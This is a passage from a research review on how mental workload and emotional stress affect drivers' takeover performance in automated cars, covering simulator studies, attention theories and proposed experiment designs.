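Both papers rely on workload ratings that drivers gave after the takeover. The researchers asked drivers to rate only the time before it, but someone who had just reacted late may still have remembered the task as harder. The experimenters assigned the tasks but not the ratings, so part of the link between rated workload and takeover time could come from slow takeovers raising the ratings.

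Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Obstacle Type and Cognitive Task on Situation Awareness*, avoided this problem by comparing two groups. 88 young drivers sat in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 53 km/h for 20 minutes, and half counted backwards aloud in twos. All were told to watch the surroundings. Each driver received four takeover requests, 7 seconds before the car would reach a deer, a traffic cone, a frog or a can. They were told to take over only if they thought the obstacle could do damage, and to press a button as soon as they understood the situation.

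The drivers who counted took 3.59 seconds to take over, and the others took 2.97. At 53 km/h, a car travels about 9 metres in the extra 0.62 seconds. Counting had no significant effect on how soon drivers pressed the button, how well they later felt they had understood the situation, or how far they turned the wheel. These results fit a delay in deciding what to do rather than in seeing the obstacle.

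The size of the delay is uncertain. The paper gives the same two averages, 3.59 and 2.97 seconds, for both moving and stationary obstacles, so one of the pairs may be a copying error. The degrees of freedom also imply that only 36 of the 88 drivers were included in this analysis. Many drivers had no takeover time for the frog or the can because they sensibly let the car handle it. The drivers included may have been unusually ready to intervene.

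Goodridge and colleagues at the University of Leeds found no such delay. Their 37 drivers used a hands-off Level 2 system at 70 mph in a motion simulator. In one drive they only watched the road, and in the other they also did a 2-back task, listening and answering aloud. Drivers rated the task's mental demand at 79 out of 100, compared with 39 for watching the road alone.

In the critical events, a car 25 metres ahead braked at the moment of the takeover request. If the driver did nothing, the gap *d* would close after a time that depends only on the other car's deceleration *a*:

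$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}}$$

Drivers had a time budget of 3 seconds when the deceleration was 5.55 m/s² and 5 seconds when it was 2 m/s². With the shorter budget, they braked sooner, after 1.16 seconds rather than 1.28, and almost twice as hard. Their lane position also varied more over the next 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36 centimetres rather than 25.

The 2-back task had no consistent effect on any of these measures. The estimate for braking time is fairly precise. With the 3-second budget, the model's 95% interval, when roughly converted to seconds, runs from 0.1 seconds faster to 0.1 seconds slower. The 0.6-second delay that Meteier and colleagues report is far outside that range.

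In one exception, drivers who had been doing the task steered more gently than those who had only watched the road when they had 3 seconds available, but more sharply when they had 5. Both differences were small, about 0.05 m/s² of lateral acceleration. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that with 5 seconds, drivers who had been doing the task decided late and then had to steer harder, but the researchers hadn't predicted this pattern.

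Despite the null result, the memory task could still have caused a few crashes or very late responses, because the analysis excluded such takeovers. The researchers removed takeovers that ended in a collision, those in which drivers reacted implausibly fast or slowly, and those in which drivers already had their hands on the wheel. This left 241 of a possible 296 critical takeovers.

Azimi and colleagues also found little effect of secondary tasks. In their simulator, 38 drivers took over after a conversation, a 2-back task or no task, when either a pedestrian walked into the road or a crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. Without a task, drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less to deal with the crashed vehicle. Conversation changed this time by −0.4 seconds (95% interval −2.8 to 2.0) and the 2-back task by 0.1 seconds (−2.4 to 2.5).

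The tasks may still have slowed drivers' reactions. Azimi and colleagues timed each takeover from the driver's first steering or pedal input, so the duration excludes reaction time. They also recorded the car's movements only once per second, which is too coarse to detect a delay of half a second. The large difference between the hazards comes partly from how the researchers defined the end of a takeover. A driver could finish by crossing into the next lane, which takes less time than braking to a stop for someone standing in the road.

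The drivers also rated the 2-back task as less mentally demanding than having no task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is tiring in itself, or that drivers neglected the task to watch the road. If they neglected it, the experiment tested a much weaker load than intended.

### After the task has ended

There is less evidence on whether a task still affects drivers after they take over, because most researchers stop measuring its effects once the driver has control. Goodridge and colleagues tracked drivers' eyes for 30 seconds before and after the takeover. During the 2-back task, the standard deviation of drivers' left-to-right gaze direction, a measure of how widely they looked around, fell from 10.0 to 5.4 degrees, and they looked less at their mirrors. A task that doesn't require the eyes can therefore still leave a driver less aware of the traffic beside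 and behind her.

After the takeover, most of this difference was gone. Gaze varied by 9.8 degrees in drivers who had been doing the task, compared with 10.6 in those who had not. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a narrowing of 1.9 degrees to a widening of 0.3, so the average effect may be zero. Some drivers looked around just as widely after the task as without it, while for others the spread was about 2 degrees narrower. Older drivers were somewhat more likely to show a lasting effect, although age explained only 10% of the variation.

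The researchers found no sign that this made manual driving worse. However, a 30-second average could hide a brief effect in the first few seconds, which matter most in an emergency. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues (2024) in which the effects of mental load lasted up to five minutes after the takeover. Because a takeover is much shorter than that, such lasting effects would matter mainly for the ordinary driving that follows.

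People have little reason to keep thinking about any of these tasks, such as a digit memory test, once it stops. An unfinished email or an unresolved argument may well stay in the mind for longer, so studies that use standard laboratory tasks probably underestimate this mechanism.

### Why the results disagree

Four of the experiments had more than 30 drivers and timed how soon they responded.

| Experiment | Comparison | Warning | What drivers had to do | Effect on takeover time |
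|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Harder or easier tablet task | 4 or 7 s | Avoid various hazards, often by changing lanes | None detected |
| Meteier and colleagues | Counting aloud or no task | 7 s | Decide whether an obstacle matters, then brake or steer | About 0.6 s longer |
| Wang and colleagues | Higher or lower rated workload | 10 s | Take an exit, avoid an accident or slow down | Longer, most steeply with calculation |
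| Goodridge and colleagues | Memory task or no task | 3 or 5 s | Brake behind a slowing car | None detected |

The type of task explains some of the disagreement. Du and colleagues' result is compatible with the delay Meteier and colleagues found, because a harder version of a task may add little once the driver is already looking at a tablet. Calculation and memory tasks also had different effects within a single experiment, which multiple resource theory allows. But the type of task can't explain why counting aloud slowed drivers down while a 2-back task didn't, since both occupy the voice and working memory and leave the eyes on the road.

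The level of automation matters mainly because it changes what drivers in the comparison group are doing. Level 2 drivers without a task are supervising the car, which can be tedious, and a moderately demanding task may keep them alert, which would offset some of its harm. The level of automation can't be the whole explanation either, because the drivers in the study by Meteier and colleagues were also watching the road, although their car was nominally at Level 3. A Level 3 driver absorbed in a film is in a different situation from all of these drivers.

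Drivers can take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget. When a car 25 metres ahead brakes hard, almost everyone reacts at once, so differences in mental load are hard to see. Goodridge and colleagues cite pooled results from earlier experiments suggesting that each extra second of time budget lengthens takeover time by about 0.3 seconds. In their own study, two extra seconds added only 0.13 seconds. But short budgets don't always hide the effect of a task. In an experiment by Wan and Wu (2018), which they also cite, reading, typing and watching videos worsened some of the harmful effects of short budgets, presumably because drivers had to look up first.

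The type of hazard best explains the remaining difference. Braking behind a slowing car is among the most automatic responses in driving, whereas drivers have no practice at deciding whether a frog justifies taking over. The cognitive control hypothesis predicts a delay only in the second case. It also fits a study by Choi and colleagues (2020), as cited by Goodridge and colleagues, in which each step up in the difficulty of a memory task added 0.3 seconds between when drivers began to steer around an obstacle and when they crossed into the next lane.

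However, Goodridge and colleagues used the hypothesis to explain a result they already had, and nobody has tested it properly at takeovers. A good test would vary the load and the hazard and measure reaction time. Azimi and colleagues varied both but didn't measure reaction time. Wang and colleagues have suitable data, because taking an exit requires a planned lane change while fog only requires slowing down, but they don't compare the effect of workload in these two situations.

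### When researchers call workload stress

In several of these studies, the researchers describe a bodily change as stress although they varied only the task or the traffic. Liu and colleagues found that drivers had the lowest heart rate variability, and the highest ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in heart rate, while summarising news, and they call this higher physiological stress. But nothing about the task was threatening, and mental effort could also explain the result. So could speaking, which can affect heart rate variability through breathing and which only this one of the three tasks required.

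Du and colleagues linked short warnings to stress partly through blinking. Students blinked less in the seconds after a 4-second warning than after a 7-second one, and those who blinked less tended to have more negative facial expressions. The correlation was 0.12, so blinking accounts for less than 2% of the variation in expression. People also blink less when they have to take in a lot of visual information quickly, as they do after a short warning.

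In their second paper, Wang and colleagues found that drivers with higher skin conductance trusted the automation less, and that drivers who trusted it more controlled the car slightly better after taking over. They suggest that trusting drivers felt less stress when they took back control, but they recorded skin conductance during the two minutes before the takeover request, so it can't show how drivers felt during the takeover. Although both papers use the same data, skin conductance rose with rated workload in the first but had no significant link with it in the second.

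In the study by Meteier and colleagues, heart rate before the takeover was almost 7 beats per minute above its resting level in drivers who counted backwards aloud, and about 1 beat below it in the others. During the takeover, the peaks in skin conductance were about half as high in the drivers who had been counting. A simpler explanation than stress is that counting took effort, and that an alarm is less startling to someone who is already active. If both signals were treated as measures of stress, the results would mean that counting backwards makes people more stressed before a takeover and less stressed during it.

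Stress could also be mistaken for workload, since the workload score in the second paper by Wang and colleagues includes frustration. Counting backwards aloud resembles the arithmetic in the Trier test, and in the study by Meteier and colleagues an experimenter listened and told drivers to continue when they stopped. Neither team asked drivers whether they felt stressed, so stress could account for a small part of the delay.

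An experiment on emotional stress therefore needs a comparison group with an equally demanding task. For example, both groups could count backwards aloud, but only one would face criticism for mistakes.

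## How stress changes attention

Psychologists have three main explanations for how stress from criticism could make drivers worse at taking over, even when their task is no harder. Stress may narrow drivers' attention, weaken their control over it, or raise their arousal past the level at which people perform best. The explanations differ on which mistakes a stressed driver will make and whether calming the driver would help.

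### Narrowed attention

Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, reviewed about 60 studies of animals and people. He concluded that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues they use. A cue is any information that can guide behaviour, such as brake lights or a movement in the mirror. When people had to follow a target and also watch for signals at the edge of their view, arousal tended to make them better at following the target and worse at noticing the signals. Easterbrook thought people's total capacity stayed the same and only its distribution changed.

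Narrowed attention therefore helps when a task depends on a few central cues but hurts when it also depends on peripheral ones. An aroused driver might brake well for the car in front but overlook a car alongside.

What counts as central depends on the person. In his 1972 review *Selective Attention and Performance in Dangerous Environments*, which drew on research with divers, Alan Baddeley argued that danger makes people concentrate on whatever they consider most important, so they do better at a task if they consider it most important and worse if they are mainly trying to stay safe. He also thought that people learn to control their fear with experience and are then less impaired. Before a takeover request, a driver may well consider her phone call most important, and a warning from the car would then be peripheral.

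This flexibility is also a weakness, because the narrowing account can explain almost any result if researchers decide only afterwards which cue was central. Orehek (2009) writes in *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link Between Arousal and Focus* that psychologists have nevertheless treated the account almost as a law. Orehek's eight studies suggest that it needs serious qualification.

### Weaker control over attention

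Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues (2007), in *Anxiety and Cognitive Performance*, proposed a different account, attentional control theory. In this theory, two systems direct attention. One follows a person's goals, as when a driver decides to check her mirror. The other responds to whatever stands out, such as a flash or a loud noise. Anxiety shifts the balance towards the second system, especially when something looks threatening. The threat can also be internal, so a driver who worries about what her manager just said has less attention left for the road.

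According to the theory, anxiety mainly impairs inhibition, the ability to ignore distractions and hold back automatic responses, and shifting, the ability to move attention between tasks. Drivers need both during a takeover because they have to switch from the secondary task to driving and keep the secondary task from distracting them.

Anxious people can compensate by trying harder. In many of the experiments that Eysenck and colleagues review, they answered as accurately as calm people but took longer. In the theory's terms, they lost efficiency rather than effectiveness. This delay can still be dangerous in a car, because a correct decision can come too late. The theory also implies that stress will do most harm when the takeover is complicated, because the driver then has the least spare capacity to compensate.

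The narrowing account and attentional control theory often lead to the same predictions. Under both, an anxious person busy with a demanding central task will miss faint or infrequent signals at the edge of her view. Their predictions differ when the peripheral signal is at least as conspicuous as the main task. The narrowing account still predicts that she will miss it, while attentional control theory predicts that she will notice it.

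Eysenck and colleagues found six studies that met this condition and judged that they favoured attentional control theory. In two of them, by Dusek and colleagues (1975, 1976), people had to remember drawings of animals shown with drawings of household objects. People who were anxious about tests remembered fewer animals than others did, but more household objects. In two others, researchers made people anxious with electric shocks or unsettling music and then showed them a central and a peripheral stimulus at once. The anxious people were much less likely to perceive the central one first.

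The review also covers a simulated driving experiment by Janelle and colleagues (1999), with distractions at the edge of the view. Anxious people looked towards the edge far more often than others but did worse at the secondary task there. A stressed driver may therefore check her mirrors often and still take in little of what they show.

Most of the evidence for the theory compares people with anxious and calm personalities on short laboratory tasks, so it only partly applies to a normally calm person who has just had a bad phone call. Gaspar and McDonald (2018) also object that it is unclear whether anxious people fail to stop distractions from capturing their attention or are slow to recover afterwards. In a car, the first problem would make a driver look at her phone when it lights up, and the second would keep her looking at it.

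### A test after a firefighting exercise

Marsh, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Acute stress is associated with increased auditory distraction*, tested the two accounts against each other in people under real strain. They studied 36 volunteers from a firefighting course who had just spent half an hour on a search-and-rescue exercise in thick smoke and temperatures of at least 60°C. The comparison group was 30 university students and staff who had done office or classroom work. Everyone then pressed keys to show whether arrows on a screen pointed left or right, while headphones played sounds they had to ignore. Most sounds were the same tone, but some were a burst of noise.

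In the first quarter of the task, the noise delayed the firefighting group's responses by 41 milliseconds and the comparison group's by 23. The difference of 18 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 4 to 33) had practically disappeared by the last quarter, about 20 minutes after the start. Both groups pressed the right key more than 90% of the time. Attentional control theory predicts this pattern of slower responses without more errors, whereas narrowed attention should have shielded the stressed group from the noise.

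However, the groups differed in more than stress. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to them, and the firefighting group had got up earlier and done hard physical work in the heat. These volunteers also rated themselves only slightly more aroused than the comparison group (11.2 against 9.5 on a scale that ends at 15), so the study is a weak test of any explanation based on arousal. The 18-millisecond effect is also small, since a car at 120 km/h travels only about 60 centimetres in that time.

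Other experiments have found the opposite, sometimes with the same kind of task. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a printed word while ignoring the word itself, which may name another colour. Stress made people worse at this in two studies by Hochman (1967, 1969), reviewed by Eysenck and colleagues. But Booth and Sharma (2009), cited by Marsh and colleagues, concluded from the same task that stress reduces attention to irrelevant information. The evidence therefore does not consistently support either account.

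### The inverted U

In the third account, performance improves as arousal rises and then gets worse, so its graph is an upside-down U. Hanoch and Vitouch (2004), in *When less is more*, credit the idea to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who in 1908 published experiments in which they gave mice electric shocks for choosing the wrong passage. When the two passages were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with medium shocks, but when the choice was easy, stronger shocks worked better. Later psychologists extended this finding from shocks and learning in mice to arousal and performance in general.

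According to this account, a driver who is drowsy after an hour of automated motorway driving may take over better if something has annoyed her a little. Calming techniques such as paced breathing would help only drivers whose arousal is already above the level at which they perform best, and could make others perform worse.

The main objection to the curve relating stress to performance is that it fits almost any result unless researchers know beforehand where the peak is. They can place stressed drivers below the peak if they do better than calm ones, and above it if they do worse. The curve also describes only overall performance and doesn't specify what a driver will overlook. In a master's thesis, *Easterbrook's Hypothesis and Eyewitness Cue Utilization*, Hill (1983) similarly argues that this line of research can't accommodate findings on arousal and selective attention.

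Psychologists have often explained the inverted U by the narrowing of attention, as Hanoch and Vitouch note. As arousal rises, a person first stops attending to irrelevant cues, which helps performance, and then to relevant ones, which harms it. The inverted U may therefore be a consequence of narrowing rather than an alternative to it.

### Missing a sound

People absorbed in a task can miss a sound they would otherwise hear easily. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness and have studied it mostly in aviation. In *A pBCI to Predict Attentional Error Before it Happens in Real Flight*, ten volunteers flew a difficult route in a real aircraft and pressed a button whenever they heard an alarm. They missed 36% of the alarms. Brain recordings suggest that the lapses affected both early and late stages of processing the sound, so the volunteers probably did not just hear the alarms and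 forget to respond.

In *The role of cognitive and perceptual loads in inattentional deafness*, 20 people directed simulated aircraft and had to report one of two kinds of tone. They failed to report 29% of those tones.

*Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, a simulator study of 13 pilots, describes two explanations for missed alarms. Either people's control of attention favours the main task at the expense of everything else, or vision dominates hearing more directly. If vision is the cause, reading a tablet should make a driver more likely to miss a takeover request than talking on the phone, but if control of attention is the cause, an absorbing call could be just as bad.

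Drivers would probably miss far fewer than a third of takeover requests, because participants in these studies had to respond to alarms repeatedly while doing something difficult, whereas a takeover request is rare and usually comes with a visual signal. Designers can also change the alarm's sound. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) supports using harsh-sounding alarms when workload is high, which would help both calm and stressed drivers.

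The aviation studies are about difficult tasks, so they don't show what stress adds. If stress makes people more responsive to sudden sounds, it should help a driver notice the takeover request, even if it does harm later. The noise that distracted the firefighting group was irrelevant to their task, but a takeover request ought to distract the driver from what she is doing. The narrowing account predicts instead that stress makes a driver who is engrossed in her call less likely to notice the request.

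Béquet, Hidalgo-Muñoz and Jallais (2021) ran a pilot study, *Stress variations and auditory omissions*, to find out how often people miss sounds during a visual task like those drivers might do in an automated car. They also wanted to know whether subtle biofeedback (showing people a signal from their own body to change their state) would reduce stress and affect the number of missed sounds. The abstract reports no results, so it is not evidence that stress makes drivers miss alarms or that biofeedback prevents it.

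### Staying locked on a task

A driver may also hear the request without turning her full attention to the road. The best evidence on this comes from *Highly automated driving* (2025), a simulator study of whether drivers' mental abilities predict a successful takeover. The researchers analysed data from 113 drivers, who each faced one critical takeover. The drivers read a scrolling text for about six minutes while the car followed another at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and three seconds later the first was in the driver's blind spot.

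Fifty drivers crashed, most of them into that first car. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and changed lanes after both cars had passed, and the other 22 merged between the two cars. These 63 drivers remembered more about the surrounding cars and their speeds than those who crashed.

All the drivers had also taken tests of attention, memory and coordination. A statistical model that combined five measures correctly classified 71% of the drivers as successful or not, compared with the 56% that would have been correct if it had predicted success for everyone. The researchers selected the model from 32,767 combinations of measures using the same 113 drivers, so it would probably be less accurate for new drivers.

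Successful drivers tended to have better spatial memory and hand-eye coordination, and to drive more per year. Drivers who collided tended to have stronger inhibitory control, although one sentence in the paper's conclusion mistakenly states the opposite. The researchers measured inhibitory control with two tests, one in which people had to ignore distracting arrows and another in which they had to stop a key press they had already begun. On the stopping test alone, the difference between successful and unsuccessful drivers was significant (p = 0.04), but it would not remain so after correcting for the number of tests.

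The researchers suggest that drivers with strong inhibitory control ignored the moving traffic to read and then found it hard to turn their attention back to the traffic. In an earlier study by Marti and colleagues (2022), which used a similar scenario, some drivers kept looking at the screen after the task had ended. The 2025 study didn't use eye tracking, so it can't show whether its drivers did the same. Peng and colleagues (2022) found no link between inhibitory control and takeovers, but their secondary task was auditory, so drivers had no reason to ignore the view of the road.

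The 2025 study did not put drivers under stress, and its findings are hard to combine with attentional control theory. If anxiety weakens inhibition, a stressed driver might block out the road less while reading. But anxiety should also impair shifting, which would make it harder for her to turn away from the text. *Highly automated driving* found no link between takeover success and a test of task switching, perhaps because the text had already stopped before the takeover request. A tense phone call could continue after the request.

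### One takeover under the three accounts

A driver might be on the phone with her manager, who is blaming her for losing a contract, when the takeover request sounds. The car ahead is braking, and another car is in her blind spot. She can brake in her lane, but if she swerves without looking, she will hit the second car.

| Account | Takeover request | Car braking ahead | Car in the blind spot |
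|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed attention | She may notice it late, because the call is central | She responds well once this car becomes central | She overlooks it, even if a warning light flashes |
| Weaker control over attention | She notices it quickly, but the call keeps drawing her back | She notices it quickly but finds it hard to look away | She forgets to check, but a flashing light catches her eye |
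| Inverted U | She responds best at medium arousal | She can still brake well at fairly high arousal | She makes mistakes at lower arousal, because the decision is harder |

All three accounts could explain why a driver swerves into the second car, so experimenters can't distinguish between them by counting collisions. They could use a warning light in the side mirror instead. If the light was conspicuous and stressed drivers still missed it more often than calm ones, that would support narrowing. If stressed drivers noticed it at least as often as calm ones, but checked the mirror less when there was no light, that would support attentional control theory.

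Experimenters could also flash a meaningless message on the tablet after the takeover request. Stressed drivers should be less likely to look at it if their attention has narrowed, but more likely to if their control over attention has weakened. Eye tracking would show where drivers looked, but given Janelle's result, experimenters should also ask them afterwards which cars they had seen.

Testing whether performance follows an inverted U as arousal rises requires at least three levels of arousal, from drowsy to highly stressed, because two levels can't show a peak. The task drivers do before the takeover request would have to be equally demanding at every level.

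## Emotional stress in takeover experiments

The second premise of the case for calming drivers is that stress itself makes takeovers worse, beyond the effect of the workload of whatever caused it. Researchers have tested stress or strong emotion at takeovers in around ten simulator experiments. In some, drivers were already upset when the takeover request came, while in others the request or the hazard on the road caused the stress. A breathing exercise before the request is meant for drivers who are already stressed, so the two cases need to be considered separately.

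### How to separate stress from workload

An experiment can separate stress from workload by varying them independently, which takes four groups of drivers. Before the takeover request, all the drivers count backwards aloud, half in ones and half in sevens. In each half, some drivers count to a friendly listener and the others to an examiner who criticises them. All four groups then get the same request and face the same hazard.

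The examiner should criticise drivers at fixed times rather than after each mistake. Otherwise the drivers counting in sevens, who make more mistakes, would get more criticism. The criticism should also be about the counting, because drivers who expect criticism of their driving have a reason to drive more carefully.

The table gives invented results for such an experiment. The figures are the standard deviation of lane position after the takeover, so higher numbers mean less steady driving.

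| Task before the request | Friendly listener | Critical examiner | Effect of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in ones (low load) | 25 cm | 28 cm | 3 cm |
| Counting in sevens (high load) | 30 cm | 41 cm | 11 cm |

Criticism adds 7 centimetres on average. It adds 8 centimetres more under high load than under low load, a difference statisticians call an interaction. An experimenter who compared only the top left and bottom right groups would find a difference of 16 centimetres and might attribute all of it to stress, although harder counting adds 5 of those centimetres even with a friendly listener.

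The experimenter would also have to check that criticism raised anxiety and that counting in sevens raised workload, ideally before the takeover, so that a near miss can't affect the answers. Even then, the design wouldn't fully separate anxiety from workload, because people who have just been criticised may worry, and worrying takes up mental capacity. But it would still show whether drivers take over better when the threat is removed and the task stays the same.

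If each driver is in only one group, such an experiment needs about 128 drivers for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation. It needs about 512 for the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size, because the interaction estimate is a difference between two differences.

Researchers have already used the parts of this design separately. Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2023) published data on 346 drivers from six simulator experiments in *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers*. Two experiments varied mental workload in an automated car, and another varied whether people relaxed before driving manually. None of the six varied both relaxation and workload.

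Adolphe Béquet's doctoral research in Lyon came closer to the question. According to Jallais, who supervised it, the thesis covered cognitive load, emotion and the redirection of attention at takeover requests. Béquet's CV (2024) lists a 2021 talk on how stress, workload and biofeedback affect attention when people do two tasks at once. It also lists a 2022 talk on how stress from a secondary task affects attention at the takeover, which is almost exactly the second premise. The CV gives only the titles of these talks, not their findings.

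### Three levels of stress in a Level 3 car

The most direct support for the premise comes from Ao Liu's master's thesis at the University of Nottingham, *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (2026). Liu tested 30 people in automated drives on a highway and on urban roads, with no stress, low stress or high stress. An anxiety questionnaire confirmed that the three levels felt different.

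High stress worsened lane keeping during takeovers on both highways and urban roads. It also made drivers more conservative on the highway, but Liu found no clear effect on the other measures on urban roads. The more conservative highway driving could be a sensible way to compensate, since slowing down gives a driver more time to correct her position. If so, poorer lane keeping is better evidence of harm than the more conservative driving.

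The thesis abstract reports harm only for high stress, so a mildly annoying call may not matter much. It gives no effect sizes and doesn't describe how Liu induced stress. The method matters for the second premise because a deadline or mental arithmetic in front of a critical listener would have raised workload too. The anxiety questionnaire shows that stress differed between the conditions, but not that workload stayed the same.

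Liu also trained three types of computer model to recognise stress from pulse and skin conductance. Liu trained each model on 29 drivers and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every driver, so the results measure how well the models work on new drivers. All three were more than 86% accurate, and the best reached 88%. As a baseline, Liu used an automated drive without stress, which is better than the usual recording of people at rest because it is closer to what the car would measure in practice.

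An accuracy of 88% would still produce many false alarms if stress before a takeover is uncommon. Suppose drivers are stressed before 50 out of 1,000 takeover requests, and the model is right 88% of the time whether they are stressed or not. It would correctly flag 44 stressed drivers but also flag 114 of the 950 who are not stressed, so almost three quarters of the drivers it flagged would not need calming.

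Liu's models relied most on variation in heart rate and on the level of skin conductance. Both also respond to excitement and mental effort, so the models might classify a driver who is enjoying a fast video game as stressed. Checking this would require testing them on drivers who are busy or excited but not distressed.

### Films that upset, bore or please

Other researchers have used film clips to change drivers' emotions before a takeover. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance*, tested 32 students at a desktop simulator. Each student did four takeovers, each after watching two four-minute clips meant to make them sad, angry, happy or calm. The clips for anger showed people being shot, and those for calm showed landscapes and city scenes. Near the end of the second clip, the car asked the student to take over,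 4 seconds before it would reach a hazard such as a cyclist or a construction zone. The expected response was to change lanes.

After the takeover, the students rated how pleasant and how arousing the clips had been. Du and colleagues used these ratings, not the intended emotions, to sort the takeovers into four groups. The table shows the average results. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a high value means an abrupt movement.

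| How students rated the clips | Takeover time | Peak acceleration | Peak jerk | Smallest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant, low arousal | 1.88 s | 6.56 m/s² | 113 m/s³ | 0.98 s |
| Unpleasant, high arousal | 1.69 s | 6.14 m/s² | 115 m/s³ | 0.77 s |
| Pleasant, low arousal | 1.79 s | 5.85 m/s² | 94 m/s³ | 0.72 s |
| Pleasant, high arousal | 1.88 s | 3.95 m/s² | 42 m/s³ | 0.67 s |

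Students took over more smoothly after pleasant clips, with lower peak acceleration (p = 0.04) and peak jerk (p = 0.01). Neither valence nor arousal had a significant effect on takeover time or the smallest time to collision. Du and colleagues explain the smoother driving with a theory that positive emotions broaden attention and the range of actions people consider, while negative emotions narrow both.

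The second and third rows are the most relevant to calming drivers, because stress is unpleasant and high in arousal while calm is pleasant and low in arousal. Peak acceleration differs by only 0.29 m/s² between these rows, less than half the standard error of either average (0.81 and 0.62). Most of the benefit of pleasant clips comes from the students who were happy and excited (bottom row). If the averages are right, cheering drivers up would improve their takeovers more than calming them down.

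But the statistical evidence is weak. The researchers ran 12 tests on four measures, and neither of the two significant results would stay significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. Because the students rated the clips after the takeover, a difficult takeover may have made them remember the film as more unpleasant. The clips probably also differed in how absorbing they were, since a shooting holds attention better than a screensaver. And the films may have produced emotion without stress.

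In *ViE-Take*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected more takeovers from fewer people. Their 21 drivers, aged 23 to 29, each took over 12 times, three times for each combination of valence and arousal. The clips used to induce emotions came from films and social media and included disasters, holiday scenes and, for boredom, lectures on mathematical analysis. Between 57% and 75% of the clips in each category produced the intended emotion, so the researchers also sorted takeovers by the emotions drivers reported.

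Calm drivers did best in this study. Their response times were classed as short in 42% of takeovers, and they tended to control the car well afterwards. Drivers in unpleasant states controlled it worst, and some crashed, whether their arousal was high or low. These results fit the proposal to calm drivers better than those of Du and colleagues do. But long response times were most common after the unpleasant, low-arousal clips (27%), which suggests boredom more than stress.

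Wang and colleagues did not test these percentages for significance, but they did test the measurements from the car. Higher arousal went with slightly gentler steering (a correlation of −0.18) and braking (−0.15), and more pleasant emotion went with a shorter minimum time to collision (−0.24). A shorter time means that the driver came closer to hitting the obstacle, although Wang and colleagues suggest that the result reflects a positive influence on safety. The averages of Du and colleagues show the same pattern, though not significantly. Drivers in a good mood may steer more smoothly partly because they leave a smaller margin, while upset drivers brake early and hard.

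All these correlations are weak, since even the largest explains less than 6% of the variation. The tests also seem to treat each driver's 12 takeovers as independent.

### Anger with the workload held constant

Studies of anger come nearer to the four-group design. In *Effects of Anger and Display Urgency on Takeover Performance in Semi-automated Vehicles*, Sanghavi, Zhang and Jeon (2020) compared angry and neutral drivers in a simulator. They had 36 people take over after a secondary task and varied how urgent the request sounded. *Exploring the influence of driver affective state and auditory display urgency* (2023), the journal article on this work, concludes that anger influenced takeover quality while urgency influenced response time.

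Angry and neutral drivers had the same kind of task before the request, so this comparison corresponds to one row of the four-group table, and a harder task can't explain the difference in quality. But drivers who are still thinking about what made them angry have less capacity for the road, so some of the effect may come from workload. Anger also differs from the stress of being unable to cope. A driver who is furious with her manager may feel fully able to answer back, and she might drive more aggressively where a frightened driver would slow down.

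An experiment can change drivers' emotions without detectably changing their mental workload. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* compared 44 drivers who were angry, happy or neutral and had either a reliable or an unreliable in-car assistant. Only physical demand differed between the emotions on the workload questionnaire, and happy drivers rated it highest. With the unreliable assistant, angry drivers took over more smoothly than happy ones, with lower jerk, so anger was not simply harmful.

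The effect of anger may also depend on how the takeover begins. *Exploring driving anger-caused impairment of takeover performance among professional taxi drivers* covers 47 taxi drivers in partially automated cars and distinguishes between takeovers that the car requests, those that drivers have to start themselves, and those they can choose to start. An angry driver may take over when she doesn't need to, which is a different problem from responding badly to a request.

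Average effects can also hide differences between people. In *Differences in driver takeover performance and physiological responses in conditionally automated driving* (2024), 42 drivers watched upsetting film clips before several takeovers. Drivers' emotional instability, a personality trait measured by questionnaire, had a significant effect on how they controlled the car sideways. Since everyone saw upsetting clips, the experiment can't show whether the clips made takeovers worse. But it suggests researchers should look for an effect of stress in emotionally unstable drivers before concluding from an average that there is none.

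### Stress that begins with the takeover request

The takeover request may startle even a calm driver, and what she sees on the road may then frighten her. Both reactions show up in her body while researchers are measuring how well she drives, so they are easy to mistake for stress she already felt before the request.

*Evaluating the impacts of situational awareness and mental stress on takeover performance* (Agrawal and Peeta, 2021) is the largest study to measure both situational awareness and stress. Agrawal and Peeta recorded 134 drivers over several simulator runs. As signs of stress, they used heart rate, adjusted for differences between people, and heart rate variability, measuring their levels before the takeover warning and their changes after it. They also tracked how often and how long drivers looked at the road while the car was driving itself.

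The takeovers were rated with the Takeover Performance Index, which combines several driving measures into one score. A single measure could mislead, because a driver can do well on it by doing badly on another. If the measures were simply added up, one hard press on the brake would count several times, because it affects several of them. The index partly corrects for such overlaps. But it's impossible to tell from a low score whether the driver braked too hard, swerved or drifted out of her lane.

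The more a driver's heart rate rose after the warning, the lower her score was. None of the other indicators had a significant effect, including heart rate and heart rate variability before the warning. The result therefore doesn't show that stress from an earlier phone call does harm, and it has several other explanations.

A high heart rate may be a result of a bad takeover rather than its cause. A driver who nearly hits a lorry gets a fright, which raises her heart rate. Because heart rate reacts slowly, a high reading may reflect how the driver felt once the danger was over. Harder steering and braking also take physical effort, which raises heart rate even without fear.

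A change in heart rate can also mislead researchers about the stress a driver already had. Suppose two drivers both reach 90 beats per minute after the warning. One was calm beforehand, at 70, and the other was still upset about a call, at 85. The calm driver's heart rate rises by 20 beats per minute and the upset driver's by only 5. Researchers who looked only at the change would conclude that the calm driver was more stressed.

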